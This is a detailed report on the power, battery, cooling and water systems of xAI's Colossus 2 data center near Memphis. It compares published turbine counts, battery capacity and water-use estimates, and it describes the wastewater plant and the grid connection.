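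But Solaris can't have supplied the whole plant. Its 950 megawatts were spread over several customers, and all 950 would have covered only a little over half of Southaven's July capacity. At least about 800 megawatts must have come from other rental companies or belonged to xAI.

xAI also has more competition for Solaris's machines than it did in 2025. By April 2026, Solaris had over 2 gigawatts under long-term contracts with three technology companies, and the Stateline venture was less than half of that. One of Solaris's other customers had learned that its grid connection was still seven to eight years away, and responded by renting more turbines for longer.

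### Counting the temporary turbines

Published counts of the temporary turbines range from seven to 69, mostly because the fleet grew quickly. xAI said in January 2026 that it was running 27 without permits, and in July Reuters reported on emails between regulators and the company's representatives in which the total was 59 (Stanciuc, 2026, *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted*).

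| Date | Temporary turbines | Capacity | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 7 | about 245 MW | Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues |
| January 2026 | 27 | not given | xAI, in Stanciuc |
| Mid-May 2026 | about 59 | about 1,300 MW | Cleanview |
| July 2026 | 69 | about 1,775 MW | State regulators, in Gaffney |

The first row includes only the seven 35-megawatt turbines that Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues saw operating. They counted a total of about 460 megawatts when they included turbines still under construction.

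The gap between 59 turbines and the company's 27 is partly due to timing. The count of 59 matches Cleanview's for mid-May, while xAI gave its number in January and kept adding turbines in between. The two numbers may also measure different things, since xAI gave the number of turbines it was running and the emails concerned turbines it had installed. The counts therefore don't prove that 27 was false in January, though xAI should still have corrected the number as its fleet more than doubled.

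The figures of 59 and 69 are also compatible. Reuters published the 59 in July, but the emails it came from could easily have been several weeks old by then. Stanciuc also reports that the emails placed "most" of the 59 in Southaven, so a few may have been elsewhere. The 69 covers only the Southaven plant and is the better figure for July.

The capacities are harder to reconcile than the counts. Between mid-May and July, the plant gained ten turbines and 475 megawatts, or 47.5 megawatts per added turbine, which is more than a 16- or 35-megawatt unit can supply. xAI may have replaced some small turbines with large ones. If the fleet had only those two sizes, the number of large units would have risen from about 19 in May to 35 in July, while the number of small ones fell from 40 to 34.

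Another possibility is that the July capacity includes some of the converted jet engines, which at 48 megawatts each would match the difference almost exactly. In that case, either regulators still counted those engines as temporary in July, or the 1,775 megawatts covers more than the 69 temporary turbines. Cleanview and the regulators may also have used different ratings for the same machines, because a turbine's rated output depends on the assumed air temperature. The evidence doesn't show which explanation is correct.

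### The permanent turbines

The 41 permanent turbines in MDEQ's permit total about 1,200 megawatts, an average of 29 megawatts each. The permit allows the turbines to be installed but is not evidence that they have been.

The best-supported count of permanent turbines in place is eight, all converted jet engines. Tom's Hardware reports that these eight have the required state permits and that the temporary turbines do not. Radar Digital's *Retired aircraft engines generate power for AI data centers* adds that the state lets the converted engines emit more than the other generators at the facility. This suggests that they are part of the permitted plant and that MDEQ set limits for each type of machine. The eight are about a fifth of the 41 turbines, but at 48 megawatts each they would provide almost a third of the permitted capacity.

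The rest probably come mainly from Stateline. Its planned 900 megawatts plus the 384 from the jet engines make 1,284 megawatts, close to the permit's total. At the end of March, Stateline had equipment worth $449.5 million, about two-thirds of what it had bought or ordered, though some of that may have been deposits on turbines still in a factory. Solaris expected start-ups in the fourth quarter, so some of these turbines may well be running by now. The number is uncertain, so eight is best treated as a minimum.

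xAI did not wait for the permanent turbines before adding more temporary ones. In April, Solaris's executives were already forecasting the change to permanent power, but by July the temporary fleet had grown by another ten. For as long as both kinds are on site, adding their capacities together overstates what the plant will have once the rented machines leave.

### Why the plant needs spare turbines

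A data center on the grid can draw on hundreds of generators across the region, so the data center's owner may not notice when one fails. Until late November 2026, Colossus 2 had only the Southaven plant. xAI therefore had to install more capacity than the computers and their cooling could ever use.

Some of the extra capacity covers maintenance, because turbines that run around the clock need planned stops for cleaning and inspection, and a major overhaul every few years. The rest of the turbines must also cover breakdowns. When a 35-megawatt unit shuts down unexpectedly, the others have seconds to make up the loss, so operators normally run more turbines than they need and keep each below full output. Turbines burn more gas per megawatt-hour at part load, so the fuel estimate above is somewhat low.

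Hot weather also reduces a turbine's output. A turbine takes in a roughly constant volume of air, but hot air is thinner, so less of it by weight passes through the machine. As a rule of thumb, output falls by a little under 1 percent per degree Celsius. Turbines are usually rated at 15 degrees, so on a 35-degree afternoon in Mississippi a 35-megawatt unit might produce about 30 megawatts. The data center's chillers also use the most electricity on hot afternoons.

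Suppose the data center needs 1,000 megawatts on such an afternoon, each turbine can produce 30, and each works 95 percent of the time. At least 34 turbines must then be working. If xAI had exactly 34, the chance of all of them working at once would be 0.95 to the 34th power, about 17 percent. With 40 turbines, the chance that at least 34 work is 99.7 percent. Those 40 have an installed capacity of 1,400 megawatts, 40 percent more than the data center needs.

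The example assumes that turbines fail independently. Spare turbines don't help if the gas pipeline loses pressure or a fault cuts the power lines to Memphis, because either problem stops all the turbines from supplying the data center.

The actual margin at Southaven has varied. The July capacity of 1,775 megawatts was about 39 percent above the roughly 1,280 megawatts the facility could draw in mid-June, close to the margin in the example. By late October, Epoch's estimate of peak demand had risen to 1,680 megawatts. The July fleet would exceed that by only 6 percent, too little to cover a hot day or even a few breakdowns. If the eight jet engines were additional to the July fleet, the total was about 2,160 megawatts and the margin about 29 percent. Otherwise, xAI had either added more turbines or could not have run everything at full power.

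The computers may also wear out the turbines. Owen (2026), in *xAI Got Permits for 15 Turbines and Ran 35*, a summary of a CNBC documentary, reports that the data center's load was "blowing out" the gas turbines, so xAI returned to the grid. This account is secondhand, gives no number of failures, and appears to be about Colossus 1. It must also be incomplete, since turbines were the main power source for Colossus 2 for most of 2026. But the mechanism is plausible, because thousands of chips working on the same model tend to start and stop together, and their demand for electricity can change much faster than a turbine can adjust.

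## What do the batteries do?

The batteries at Colossus 2 can absorb sudden changes in the computers' demand and take over at once when a turbine fails. They also let the site stop drawing power from TVA for a few hours when supply is short. They are Tesla Megapacks, lithium-ion batteries the size of shipping containers. A satellite image from July 2026 shows 720 of them, enough to run a one-gigawatt load for just under three hours. SemiAnalysis counted 1,377 in November.

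### Why the demand swings

In a training run, each chip works on its own share of the data and then exchanges results with the others. No chip can continue without those results, so nearly all of them pause together and use far less power while they wait.

*EasyRider* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a job on 50,000 GPUs that draws 35 megawatts while computing and 7 while communicating. It reports that large clusters can shed 80 to 95 percent of their load in a fraction of a second. This happens every few seconds, at the end of each training step, and less predictably when the run saves its progress, restarts or hits a fault.

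Utilities can detect these swings from outside the data center. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (2026) reports that Dominion, a Virginia utility, recorded a regular pulse of about 0.4 cycles per second in a year of measurements. Engineers first mistook it for a stability problem on the grid. According to the same review, a GPU can change its power draw within microseconds, but its power supply slows the change, so a whole facility takes at least about 50 milliseconds to ramp up or down.

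That is still much too fast for a gas turbine to follow. The servers of Colossus 2's first cluster draw about 210 megawatts, so an 80 percent drop is 168 megawatts. According to Jensen and colleagues, a fast gas turbine can change its output by 10 to 20 megawatts a minute. SemiAnalysis saw seven turbines operating in September 2025. Together, seven turbines would need at least 72 seconds to cut their output by 168 megawatts, and the chips would have resumed computing long before then.

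In the meantime, the surplus power speeds up the turbines' shafts. A typical generator stores about four seconds' worth of its full output in its spinning parts, so seven 35-megawatt units hold about 980 megajoules. A surplus of 168 megawatts adds 17 percent to that in one second. Frequency rises with the square root of the stored energy, so in that second the plant's frequency would climb from 60 cycles per second to about 65 if nothing intervened. Texas's grid operator treats frequencies above 60.4 as dangerous, and this plant would pass that level in less than a tenth of a second. The turbines' controls would limit the rise by starting to cut the fuel, but probably not enough to keep the generators from tripping.

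This example assumes that the whole cluster is working on one job. xAI rents part of Colossus 2 to other companies, and separate jobs do not pause at the same moment. *AI Training Load Fluctuations at Gigawatt-scale* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Pandey, 2025) also notes that answering users' questions produces smaller swings than training, but predicts that the difference will shrink. Data on the actual swings at Colossus 2 are not public.

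### Smoothing the swings

The cheapest fix is to give the chips pointless work during the pauses so that their power use never drops. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) reports that such software eliminated the training pulses from a large cluster. But the method wastes electricity, which Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues estimate would cost a gigawatt site tens of millions of dollars a year. The method also doesn't help if the software crashes.

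Capacitors can handle the fastest changes in power demand because they release energy almost instantly, though they store only a little. Nvidia builds them into its GB300 racks, which hold most of the chips at Colossus 2. Jensen and colleagues say these capacitors cover changes lasting up to about 60 milliseconds. The racks can also limit how quickly their power draw rises at startup and burn extra power to soften a drop.

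Pauses of a second or more need batteries. *Source Side Mitigation of AI Datacenter Power Fluctuations* (2026) recommends combining the two technologies, because batteries hold more energy but are less suited to constant rapid cycling. Tesla, which has a commercial interest because it sells Megapacks, has told grid operators that they can respond within milliseconds as well as over minutes.

When demand drops, the batteries charge with the surplus, and when demand returns, they discharge until the turbines catch up. This takes very little energy but a lot of power. Absorbing 168 megawatts for one second takes 47 kilowatt-hours, about 1 percent of what a single Megapack can store, but at roughly 2 megawatts each, about 85 Megapacks would have to charge at full rate. If one job used all 830 megawatts of server power that the site had in June 2026, an 80 percent drop in its demand would require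 about 330 Megapacks.

With batteries at the edge of the site, the swings still pass through the wiring and transformers between the racks and the batteries, and one failure in the central system can expose the whole plant. Jensen and colleagues therefore favor a small battery in each rack, the design they built and tested. Their argument is good if smoothing is the only goal. But xAI also needs to keep the data center running through a four-hour cut in grid power, and a rack battery sized for swings of a few seconds would not do that.

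### The evidence for each job

Public statements about Colossus 2 mention two uses for the batteries, curtailment and backup. Curtailment is better documented. Novaknown's *AI’s Battery Backup Still Leaves Your Air With 69 Gas Turbines* (2026) describes an arrangement under which the site must be able to leave TVA's system for up to four hours on request and keep running on batteries and on-site generation. No public record yet shows xAI doing this at Colossus 2.

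The evidence that the batteries provide backup power comes from xAI. Basenor's *xAI Building 1.2GW Power Plant to Run Its AI Supercomputer*, a blog post that relays the company's announcements, reports that in March 2026 xAI promised enough backup power for all of Memphis.

If a 35-megawatt turbine stops, about 18 Megapacks can immediately replace its output for two hours, which is plenty of time to start another turbine. The batteries could also save fuel, because xAI could keep fewer turbines running at part load in case one failed. If the gas supply failed, the batteries would give xAI time to save its training runs and shut down in an orderly way, or to bring in grid power, which the site now has.

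xAI probably uses the batteries at Colossus 2 to smooth swings in power demand, though the evidence is indirect. Tesla markets Megapacks for this purpose, and Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues describe the ones at Colossus 1 as xAI's answer to load swings. CNBC also gave a secondhand account of swings "blowing out" turbines, which would give xAI a good reason to smooth them.

The batteries may also hold voltage and frequency steady, though this inference is less certain. Until the TVA connection, Colossus 2 ran on microgrids, small power systems separate from the public grid, according to a Commercial Appeal report cited by Voltgrid News. Some equipment on a microgrid has to set the frequency of the alternating current. The turbines can do this, and so can batteries with *grid-forming* inverters, which generate their own voltage wave. Ordinary inverters measure an existing wave and add current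 to it. *From Grid to Chip* (2026), a review of AI data centers' power systems, lists grid-forming batteries among the ways to stabilize AI loads, but xAI has not said whether its batteries are grid-forming.

Because Colossus 2 is connected to the grid, its batteries could also keep its load steady when the grid's voltage drops briefly. A fault on a distant line can make the voltage sag for a fraction of a second, and data centers often respond by switching to their own backup supply. In July 2024, a fault in Virginia caused data centers drawing 1,500 megawatts to disconnect at once, which left the grid with a sudden surplus of power. Tesla proposes that Megapacks charge from the grid during a voltage sag, so that the load on the grid stays about the same. No source confirms that xAI does this at Colossus 2.

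### How many Megapacks there are

According to Epoch AI, the first Megapack batteries were connected to the Colossus 2 building by September 8, 2025. SemiAnalysis published an image of Megapacks near the site that month, and Epoch's satellite images show more of them in January 2026.

Canary Media's *xAI has quietly built a massive battery at its Memphis data center* gave the first published count, 720 containers, based on a satellite image from July 11, 2026. Neither Tesla nor xAI has confirmed that number. Knuhtsen and colleagues counted 1,377 in their SemiAnalysis report of November 3, so the total had nearly doubled.

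The batteries are probably Megapack 2 XLs, which store about 3.9 megawatt-hours each. Together, 720 of them would store 2.8 gigawatt-hours, the same as Canary Media's estimate. The table shows how long full batteries could power the facility with no other supply, under each estimate of their capacity. The last column uses Epoch's October estimate of the facility's maximum draw, 1,680 megawatts.

| Estimate | Megapacks | Stored energy | At 1,000 MW | At 1,680 MW |
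|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 11, Canary Media | 720 | 2.8 GWh | 2.8 hours | 1.7 hours |
| August 20, xAI to TVA's board, in Novaknown | not given | 3.3 GWh | 3.3 hours | 2.0 hours |
| November, count by Knuhtsen and colleagues | 1,377 | 5.4 GWh | 5.4 hours | 3.2 hours |
| November, storage figure by Knuhtsen and colleagues | not given | 5.9 GWh | 5.9 hours | 3.5 hours |

These times are upper limits. Batteries lose capacity with age, and operators rarely drain them completely.

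The two November figures do not quite match, because 5.9 gigawatt-hours across 1,377 Megapacks is about 4.3 megawatt-hours each, not 3.9. Some of the units may be Tesla's newer Megapack 3, which stores about 5 megawatt-hours. Or the 5.9 gigawatt-hours may include batteries that had not arrived, since SemiAnalysis describes that capacity as "already being installed". The August figure is equivalent to about 850 Megapacks of 3.9 megawatt-hours each. That is 130 more than in the July image, which fits a site that was still growing.

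The batteries' power rating is less certain than their stored energy. Tesla sells the Megapack 2 XL in a two-hour version that delivers nearly 2 megawatts and a four-hour version that delivers about 1, so the 720 units could supply from 720 to 1,400 megawatts. If they are all the four-hour version, they could supply 700 megawatts for four hours but could not carry a full gigawatt, even briefly.

Novaknown also reports that MLGW's chief executive, Doug McGowen, spoke of 2,000 megawatts behind the meter. Supplying that from batteries alone would take at least 1,000 Megapacks, more than in the July or August figures, so McGowen may have been including generators or batteries still to come.

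xAI also had too few batteries installed to keep its promise to back up all of Memphis. Even the city's winter demand, 1,700 to 1,800 megawatts, is above the highest estimate of the July batteries' output. If the 1,377 units in November are the two-hour version, they could deliver about 2,700 megawatts, enough to cover winter demand for a few hours but not the summer record of nearly 3,500.

All of these estimates describe a very large battery. Edwards & Sanborn in California, one of the largest in the United States, has about 1,066 megawatts of power and stores 3.3 gigawatt-hours. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues cite 2024 industry prices of roughly $190 to $400 per kilowatt-hour, at which 5.9 gigawatt-hours would cost between $1.1 billion and $2.4 billion. The lower end is more likely because Tesla's average selling price has fallen since then.

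### Riding through a cut in grid power

On August 20, 2026, xAI's Riley Trettel told TVA's board that the battery was "not yet connected to TVA's grid". The battery was probably already in use, since Epoch had seen a connection between it and the building almost a year earlier. The Daily Memphian described the battery's late-November link to TVA as the AI boom's first between a publicly owned utility and one of the world's most powerful battery systems.

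xAI has not published its procedure for a curtailment. From the equipment on site and the way such programs usually work, it would go roughly like this:

1. TVA warns xAI that supply may run short. Utilities typically give a day's notice of a possible event, and about three hours' notice of the likely time.
2. xAI fills the batteries and starts any turbines that are standing by.
3. The batteries raise their output as the site's draw from TVA falls, so the computers see no interruption.
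4. The turbines and batteries share the load until TVA ends the event.
5. xAI returns to grid power and recharges the batteries, preferably after demand in the region has fallen.

The battery capacity this requires depends on how many turbines are available. Suppose TVA withdraws 1,000 megawatts for four hours. If xAI has enough idle turbines to replace all of it, and they take ten minutes to start, the batteries must provide less than 170 megawatt-hours. If it has none, they must provide 4,000 megawatt-hours, which is more than the July batteries could hold but less than SemiAnalysis's November figures.

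xAI could also reduce the computers' demand. *From Grid to Chip* describes a test on a 130-kilowatt GPU cluster in which software slowed or moved some of the work in response to grid requests, while the priority jobs kept their normal service. That is about the power of one rack at Colossus 2, so it is only modest evidence for a gigawatt site. Pausing work also costs xAI money, and its contracts with tenants may limit how much it can pause.

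Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues warn that if many large customers charge their batteries before an expected 5 p.m. peak, they could create a new peak at 1 or 2 p.m. They also point out that a battery cannot use the same energy twice. If xAI drains its batteries for TVA, it will have little stored energy left if a turbine fails that evening.

### Could batteries cover a shortfall?

Knuhtsen and colleagues say the site's power supply could fall more than 300 megawatts short, and suggest that batteries combined with gas could cover the shortfall. Whether this would work depends mostly on how long the shortfall lasts each day.

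Other figures for early 2027 give a gap of similar size. Epoch's projection of 1,776 megawatts of IT power implies a facility peak of about 2,400 megawatts. If TVA supplies 1,000 megawatts and the permanent turbines supply 1,200, the facility would be about 200 megawatts short at peak. On a hot afternoon, the turbines might produce only about 1,030 megawatts, which would increase the gap to about 370 megawatts.

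Covering a 370-megawatt gap for six hours takes 2.2 gigawatt-hours, which even the July batteries could supply. About a tenth of the energy is lost in charging and discharging, so xAI would need nearly 2.5 gigawatt-hours to recharge them, or about 140 megawatts over the other 18 hours of the day. To leave enough power for that, the site's demand in those hours would have to average no more than about 2,060 megawatts, 14 percent below its peak. This seems achievable, because cooling takes less power at night and the chips rarely all run at full power.

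The plan has little room for error, however. It assumes that all the permanent turbines are installed and working, that the temporary ones are gone, and that Musk's figure of almost a gigawatt from TVA is right. It also assumes that TVA does not ask xAI to use less power on the same afternoon, although utilities most often make such requests on hot afternoons. Without TVA's power, the gap would be 1,370 megawatts, or 5.5 gigawatt-hours over four hours. A full 5.9-gigawatt-hour battery could cover that, but would have almost nothing left for the rest of the day's peak. xAI would probably have to pause some computing or keep some temporary turbines.

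Batteries cannot fill a gap that lasts all day. A constant shortfall of 300 megawatts adds up to 7.2 gigawatt-hours a day, so even 5.9 gigawatt-hours of storage would run out in less than 20 hours, and there would be no surplus power to recharge it. The doubling that Musk promised in December 2026 would leave a much larger gap, well over 1,000 megawatts even with power from TVA and all the permanent turbines.

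For the same reason, adding batteries does not by itself reduce the amount of gas that xAI burns. A constant load of one gigawatt uses 24 gigawatt-hours a day, all of which generators must produce. Before the grid connection, that energy came from the turbines in Southaven, and storing it in the batteries took slightly more gas than using it directly because some was lost in charging. Better smoothing may have saved some fuel by letting the turbines run more efficiently, but in September 2026 Novaknown found no public evidence that the batteries had reduced generator use. With TVA connected, xAI can charge the batteries from the grid at night and run fewer turbines the next day.

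## How is Colossus 2 cooled, and how much water does that take?

Colossus 2 sheds most of its heat by blowing outside air over coils of warm fluid. This takes more electricity than evaporating water would, but far less water. The site's water use is uncertain because no meter readings are public. An outside estimate from January 2026 is about 900,000 gallons a day for a site a third of its present size. xAI began building a roughly $80 million plant to recycle wastewater for cooling, then stopped in April 2026. City officials expect work to resume in January 2027, but the plant is next to Colossus 1 and may never supply Colossus 2.

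### From the chip to the outside air

Nearly every watt that IT equipment uses becomes heat, as Data Center Frontier's *Tech Explainer* notes, so by October 2026 Colossus 2 had up to 1,246 megawatts of it to get rid of. In liquid-cooled racks like the ones xAI uses, most of it leaves in four steps:

1. Liquid flows through a metal plate on top of each chip and picks up the heat.
2. Pumps send the warm liquid to a heat exchanger, where the heat passes through thin metal walls into a second loop of water. The two liquids never mix.
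3. The second loop carries the heat out of the building.
4. Outdoor units pass the heat to the air, and the cooled water returns.

Air still cools about 20 percent or more of the load in such racks, according to *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of data centers' demands on public water systems. Indoor units blow that air over cold coils, so its heat also goes into a water loop.

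A 130-kilowatt rack transfers about 104 kilowatts of heat to its liquid coolant. If the coolant is mostly water and warms by 10 degrees Celsius, about 2.5 liters must pass through the rack every second. The flow for the whole site is about 30 metric tons a second, but the loops reuse the same water, so they consume almost none. Whether a data center uses much water depends on the outdoor units in the last step.

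### What a Memphis summer does to each kind of cooler

A *dry cooler* is a large radiator with fans. It uses little electricity, but it cannot cool water below the outside air temperature. On a 35°C afternoon, the water might come back at 40 to 45°C. Liquid-cooled AI servers can accept warmer water than air-cooled ones, as Han and colleagues point out, so dry coolers can handle much of the load for most of the year. The air-cooled part of each rack needs colder water.

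An *air-cooled chiller* works like a refrigerator. A refrigerant absorbs heat from the water, a compressor squeezes the refrigerant until it is hotter than the outside air, and fans blow the heat away. This produces cold water even on hot days, but the compressor has to work harder as the temperature rises, and each chiller can remove less heat.

*Evaporative towers* cool water by letting some of it evaporate, which carries heat away. Without a compressor, they can cool water below the air temperature, down to a limit called the wet-bulb temperature. At 35°C and 50 percent humidity, that limit is about 27°C, so a tower could supply water at around 30°C. The limit would be much lower in a desert, so towers have less of an advantage in Memphis's humid summers.

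A hybrid, the *adiabatic* cooler, runs dry in mild weather. In hot weather, it sprays a mist into the incoming air to cool it first.

### The cooling equipment at Colossus 2

xAI started with the roughly 120 chillers, good for about 200 megawatts, that analysts counted in 2025. In 2026 it turned to large banks of fans, which Epoch AI identifies as dry cooling. By January 13, one array beside the first building was almost complete and two more were under construction. By April 6, the first was running, a second with larger fans was about half finished, and work had begun on an array for the second building. xAI added more chillers during the same months.

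By June, the original chillers accounted for less than a quarter of the site's cooling. Epoch expected xAI to finish the arrays under construction and add three more for the third building by February 2027, providing about 540 more megawatts of cooling. Epoch counted that building as operational in October, so xAI has probably already installed much of this cooling or brought in mobile coolers.

SemiAnalysis analysts Bontigui and Patel (2026) describe the equipment differently. They wrote in *From Tokens to Burgers* in January that the site would have around 130 dry coolers and 135 adiabatic units, enough for 400 megawatts of IT power. The 130 "dry coolers" may be mostly the chillers that Epoch counted, since those use no water either. The 135 adiabatic units may then be Epoch's first fan array. Epoch describes the arrays as 6 by 24, so each would have 144 units if every position holds one.

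If that is right, the two groups disagree mainly about whether the fan array sprays water. This is hard to tell from above, because an adiabatic cooler is essentially a dry cooler with nozzles or wet pads at the air intake. Spraying makes a large difference to the site's water use.

### Electricity or water

Epoch's October estimates imply that Colossus 2 needs up to 434 megawatts beyond its IT power. SemiAnalysis gives a rule of thumb that cooling takes 60 to 80 percent of a data center's non-IT electricity. That would be 260 to 350 megawatts, about as much as the whole facility needed in January. The yearly average is lower, and Bontigui and Patel assume that total facility energy is only 1.15 times IT energy.

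The best comparison of dry and evaporative cooling comes from Nevada, where, according to Han and colleagues, one company's mostly dry data center had an annual power usage effectiveness 6.4 to 10.2 percent higher than its evaporative one. The large cloud companies in their study average 1.11. If evaporative cooling achieved that average, dry cooling would take an extra 71 to 113 megawatts, averaged over the year, for each gigawatt of IT power. Generating that much in simple-cycle turbines like those at Southaven would burn about 16 to 26 million cubic feet of gas a day. The difference in Memphis may be somewhat smaller, since evaporative cooling works better in Nevada's dry air.

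Han and colleagues also cite industry figures that water cooling reduces electricity use by 25 to 35 percent. Savings that large can't apply to Colossus 2. At a ratio of 1.35, a gigawatt of IT power requires 1.35 gigawatts in total. Cutting that by 35 percent would leave less than the servers alone use, and cutting it by 25 percent would leave almost nothing for fans, pumps and electrical losses. The figures probably come from comparisons with older air-cooled designs, or from comparisons on the hottest days.

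Bontigui and Patel assume that evaporative cooling uses 0.45 gallons of water per kilowatt-hour of heat. This is reasonable, since evaporating a gallon absorbs about 2.5 kilowatt-hours, which works out to about 0.4 gallons per kilowatt-hour. A gigawatt of heat is 24 million kilowatt-hours a day, so at their rate, removing all of it by evaporation would use 10.8 million gallons a day. Han and colleagues put the peak daily water supply for a gigawatt of evaporatively cooled IT power at 5 to 25 million gallons, and more in hot climates.

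By these figures, evaporation would use about 4 to 6 gallons of water for each kilowatt-hour it saves. Bontigui and Patel think regulations should always allow water-cooled chillers because the chillers save so much power. xAI has been short of electricity, so the saving is attractive, especially on hot afternoons. But supplying 10 million gallons a day requires large pipes and the water utility's agreement, which could take years to arrange.

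### How much water the sites use

The published figures for Colossus 1 and Colossus 2 are easy to confuse, and only Colossus 1 has figures for actual use.

| Site | Period | Gallons a day | Type of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1 | 2024 | 1 million to 1.3 million | Projections |
| Colossus 1 | August–September 2025 | about 381,000 | Utility bills |
| Colossus 1 | March 2026 | 812,502 | Purchases from MLGW |
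| Colossus 2 | January 2026 | about 910,000 | Model, for 400 MW of IT power |
| Both | Reported May 2026 | up to 3.7 million | xAI's request to MLGW |

The early projections for Colossus 1 come from WREG and from WKNO's *MLGW & The Aquifer*, a television interview that gave the higher figure as a maximum. *What a year's worth of xAI power bills tell us* (Hardiman, 2025) found that actual use had never come close to a million gallons a day. The bill for August and early September was the highest of those available for 2025. By March, use had more than doubled, according to figures from the advocacy group Protect Our Aquifer in the Memphis Flyer. March is a cool month, so summer use may well have passed a million gallons a day.

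Bontigui and Patel estimate Colossus 2's water use from its heat output. They assume 400 megawatts of IT power, multiply by 1.15 to include the rest of the facility, and assume 70 percent utilization, which gives 2.8 billion kilowatt-hours of heat a year. They also assume that the adiabatic units run wet 30 percent of the time and that evaporation handles 70 percent of the heat during those hours. At 0.45 gallons per kilowatt-hour, 267 million gallons would evaporate in a year. Flushing the equipment would take another 66 million.

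Their headline figure of 346 million gallons a year also includes a share of the water that factories used to make the chips, which doesn't come from Memphis. They compare the total with the water footprint of about two and a half In-N-Out burger restaurants. This helps readers judge the size of the annual volume, but most of a burger's water goes to growing cattle feed across a wide area, while Colossus 2 draws on one local supply.

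The site would also use more water on hot days than its annual average, and a water utility has to build enough capacity for the day of highest use. If the units ran wet around the clock for 30 percent of the year, or about 110 days, the site would use about 3 million gallons on each of those days. Han and colleagues find that a data center's highest daily use is often six times its average and sometimes more than ten times.

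xAI's request gives a rough check on the model. Wittenberg and Willson (2026), in *XAI sidelines major water reuse project as IPO looms*, report MLGW's statement that the company asked for up to 3.7 million gallons a day across Colossus 1 and Colossus 2. If Colossus 1 takes its projected maximum of 1.3 million, 2.4 million remain for Colossus 2. A completely dry site would need hardly any of that, so xAI probably does evaporate some water there, or at least wants to be able to.

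But extending the January model to 1,246 megawatts gives more than 9 million gallons of water on a hot day, far more than xAI requested. So the newer arrays probably use less water than the model assumes, unless xAI has since asked for more. The request may also leave out the building in Southaven, which is outside MLGW's territory.

Colossus 2 had only a small water connection at first. MLGW (2025) said in May that the Tulane Road building was on an existing 4- to 6-inch main, that xAI had not requested more water, and that the site wasn't using a significant amount. A 6-inch pipe typically carries about half a million to a million gallons a day, so the site would need a larger connection to take 2.4 million gallons a day.

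The Southaven turbines probably add little to Colossus 2's water use. Bontigui and Patel say the turbines consume no water because the plant has no steam system. That is broadly right for a simple-cycle plant, although some turbines, including many converted jet engines, inject water to reduce NOx (nitrogen oxides). Whether xAI's turbines do this, and how much water it takes, is not public.

### The wastewater recycling plant

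The city's T.E. Maxson plant treats about 70 million gallons of sewage a day and discharges the treated water into the Mississippi River. xAI's recycling plant would filter some of that water through ceramic membranes, making it clean enough for industrial cooling. The Tennessee Department of Environment and Conservation's *Fact Sheet on Water Quality State Operating Permit SOP-24025* (2025) allows for up to 13.5 million gallons a day and lists three users: xAI, TVA's Allen power plant and the Nucor steel mill.

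MLGW and the city had wanted such a plant for years but lacked the money. They suggested one in their first meetings with xAI, which offered to build it at its own expense. Nucor had dropped out by the groundbreaking in October 2025. The Daily Memphian's *'This is what progress looks like,' xAI breaks ground* (2025) put the cost at more than $80 million and the completion date at the end of 2026.

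Work on the plant stopped in April 2026. Musk wrote that xAI had to finish its second data center and make it "extremely stable" first. Doug McGowen of MLGW hinted at a different reason, saying the utility had estimated the cost at $200 million from the start, while xAI hoped to spend $80 million. Epoch estimates Colossus 2's capital cost at $35.8 billion as of June, and $200 million is about half a percent of that. xAI could afford the plant, so the delay looks more like a matter of priorities than of cost.

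The city has little power to make xAI finish the wastewater-treatment plant. It sold xAI the land with a right to buy it back if construction did not begin, but construction has begun. In June, Mayor Paul Young said that xAI had committed to resuming work by the first quarter of 2027, and residents demanded the promise in writing (Johnson, 2026, *Public Urges Written Confirmation on Wastewater Treatment Facility*). The original engineers had left, and Wastewater Digest reported that xAI would need a new design team. A company letter followed in September. *After delays, officials confirm construction of SpaceXSI's wastewater-treatment plant will resume*, published in The Daily Memphian on November 20, gives the restart date as January.

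The main problem with using the plant for Colossus 2 is that it is about 8.5 miles away, so xAI would have to truck the water or buy the right to lay a pipeline through southwest Memphis. A million gallons a day would fill about 170 tanker trucks. xAI's Brent Mayo said in 2025 that the plant could potentially serve Colossus 2, but MLGW now says it will not.

Bontigui and Patel suggest that the recycled-water plant could still make Colossus 2 "net zero" for water. This could work only if savings elsewhere offset Colossus 2's use. TVA's Allen power plant uses about 3 million gallons of drinking water a day. Switching it and Colossus 1 to recycled water would save roughly 4 million gallons a day, slightly more than xAI has requested for both data centers. There is no offset until the recycled-water plant opens, and less than half of its capacity has an obvious customer now that Nucor has left.

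### The Memphis Sand Aquifer

All of Memphis's drinking water comes from the Memphis Sand Aquifer, a deep layer of water-bearing sand. A layer of clay above it keeps out polluted water from nearer the surface, but the clay has gaps. Wittenberg and Willson cite a 2023 study by the University of Memphis and MLGW that lists six known breaches and 36 suspected ones. Pumping near a breach lowers the pressure in the aquifer and can draw shallow water down through the gap.

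The best-known danger to the aquifer is near Colossus 1, where coal ash at TVA's former Allen plant has raised fears of arsenic contamination. In 2019, residents' opposition led TVA to give up plans to use its own wells there. TVA says its ash has not affected the aquifer. MLGW's Davis well field serves the industrial park, where recycled water could replace almost 6 million gallons a day, about 20 percent of the field's capacity. The effect of Colossus 2 depends on which wells supply it and how close they are to a breach, but the published figures don't show either.

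McGowen is confident about the overall quantity of water, and wrote in *MLGW on why Memphis' water future is secure* in September 2026 that the system is "sustainably replenishing itself" because of natural recharge and lower local demand, but warned against complacency. Scott Schoefernacker of Protect Our Aquifer agrees that there is a lot of water, but worries more about contamination and falling water levels as pumping increases. Both can be right, because an aquifer can hold plenty of water and still let pollution into particular wells. Daniel Larsen, a geologist at the University of Memphis, says researchers lack up-to-date independent data on groundwater near the old coal plant and Colossus 1, so they cannot yet tell whether the added pumping has increased the risk of contamination.

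## How did Colossus 2 get onto the TVA grid, and who pays for it?

TVA connected Colossus 2 to its grid in late November 2026, three months after its board approved the load. xAI agreed to build the lines and transformers, and it buys the power directly from TVA at a new data-center rate, about 10 percent above the old one. Musk says the link will bring almost a gigawatt. TVA has not confirmed that amount or published the calculation behind its claim that the new rate protects households.

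### Why a gigawatt connection usually takes years

A utility can connect a house within days because the wires in the street have room for it. A gigawatt is nearly 3 percent of the highest demand TVA has ever met, a little over 35 gigawatts in January 2025. Connecting a load that large usually takes five steps, some of which can overlap:

1. The utility's engineers simulate the grid with the new load. They check whether any line or transformer would overload if another one failed, and whether voltages would stay within limits. This often takes six months to two years.
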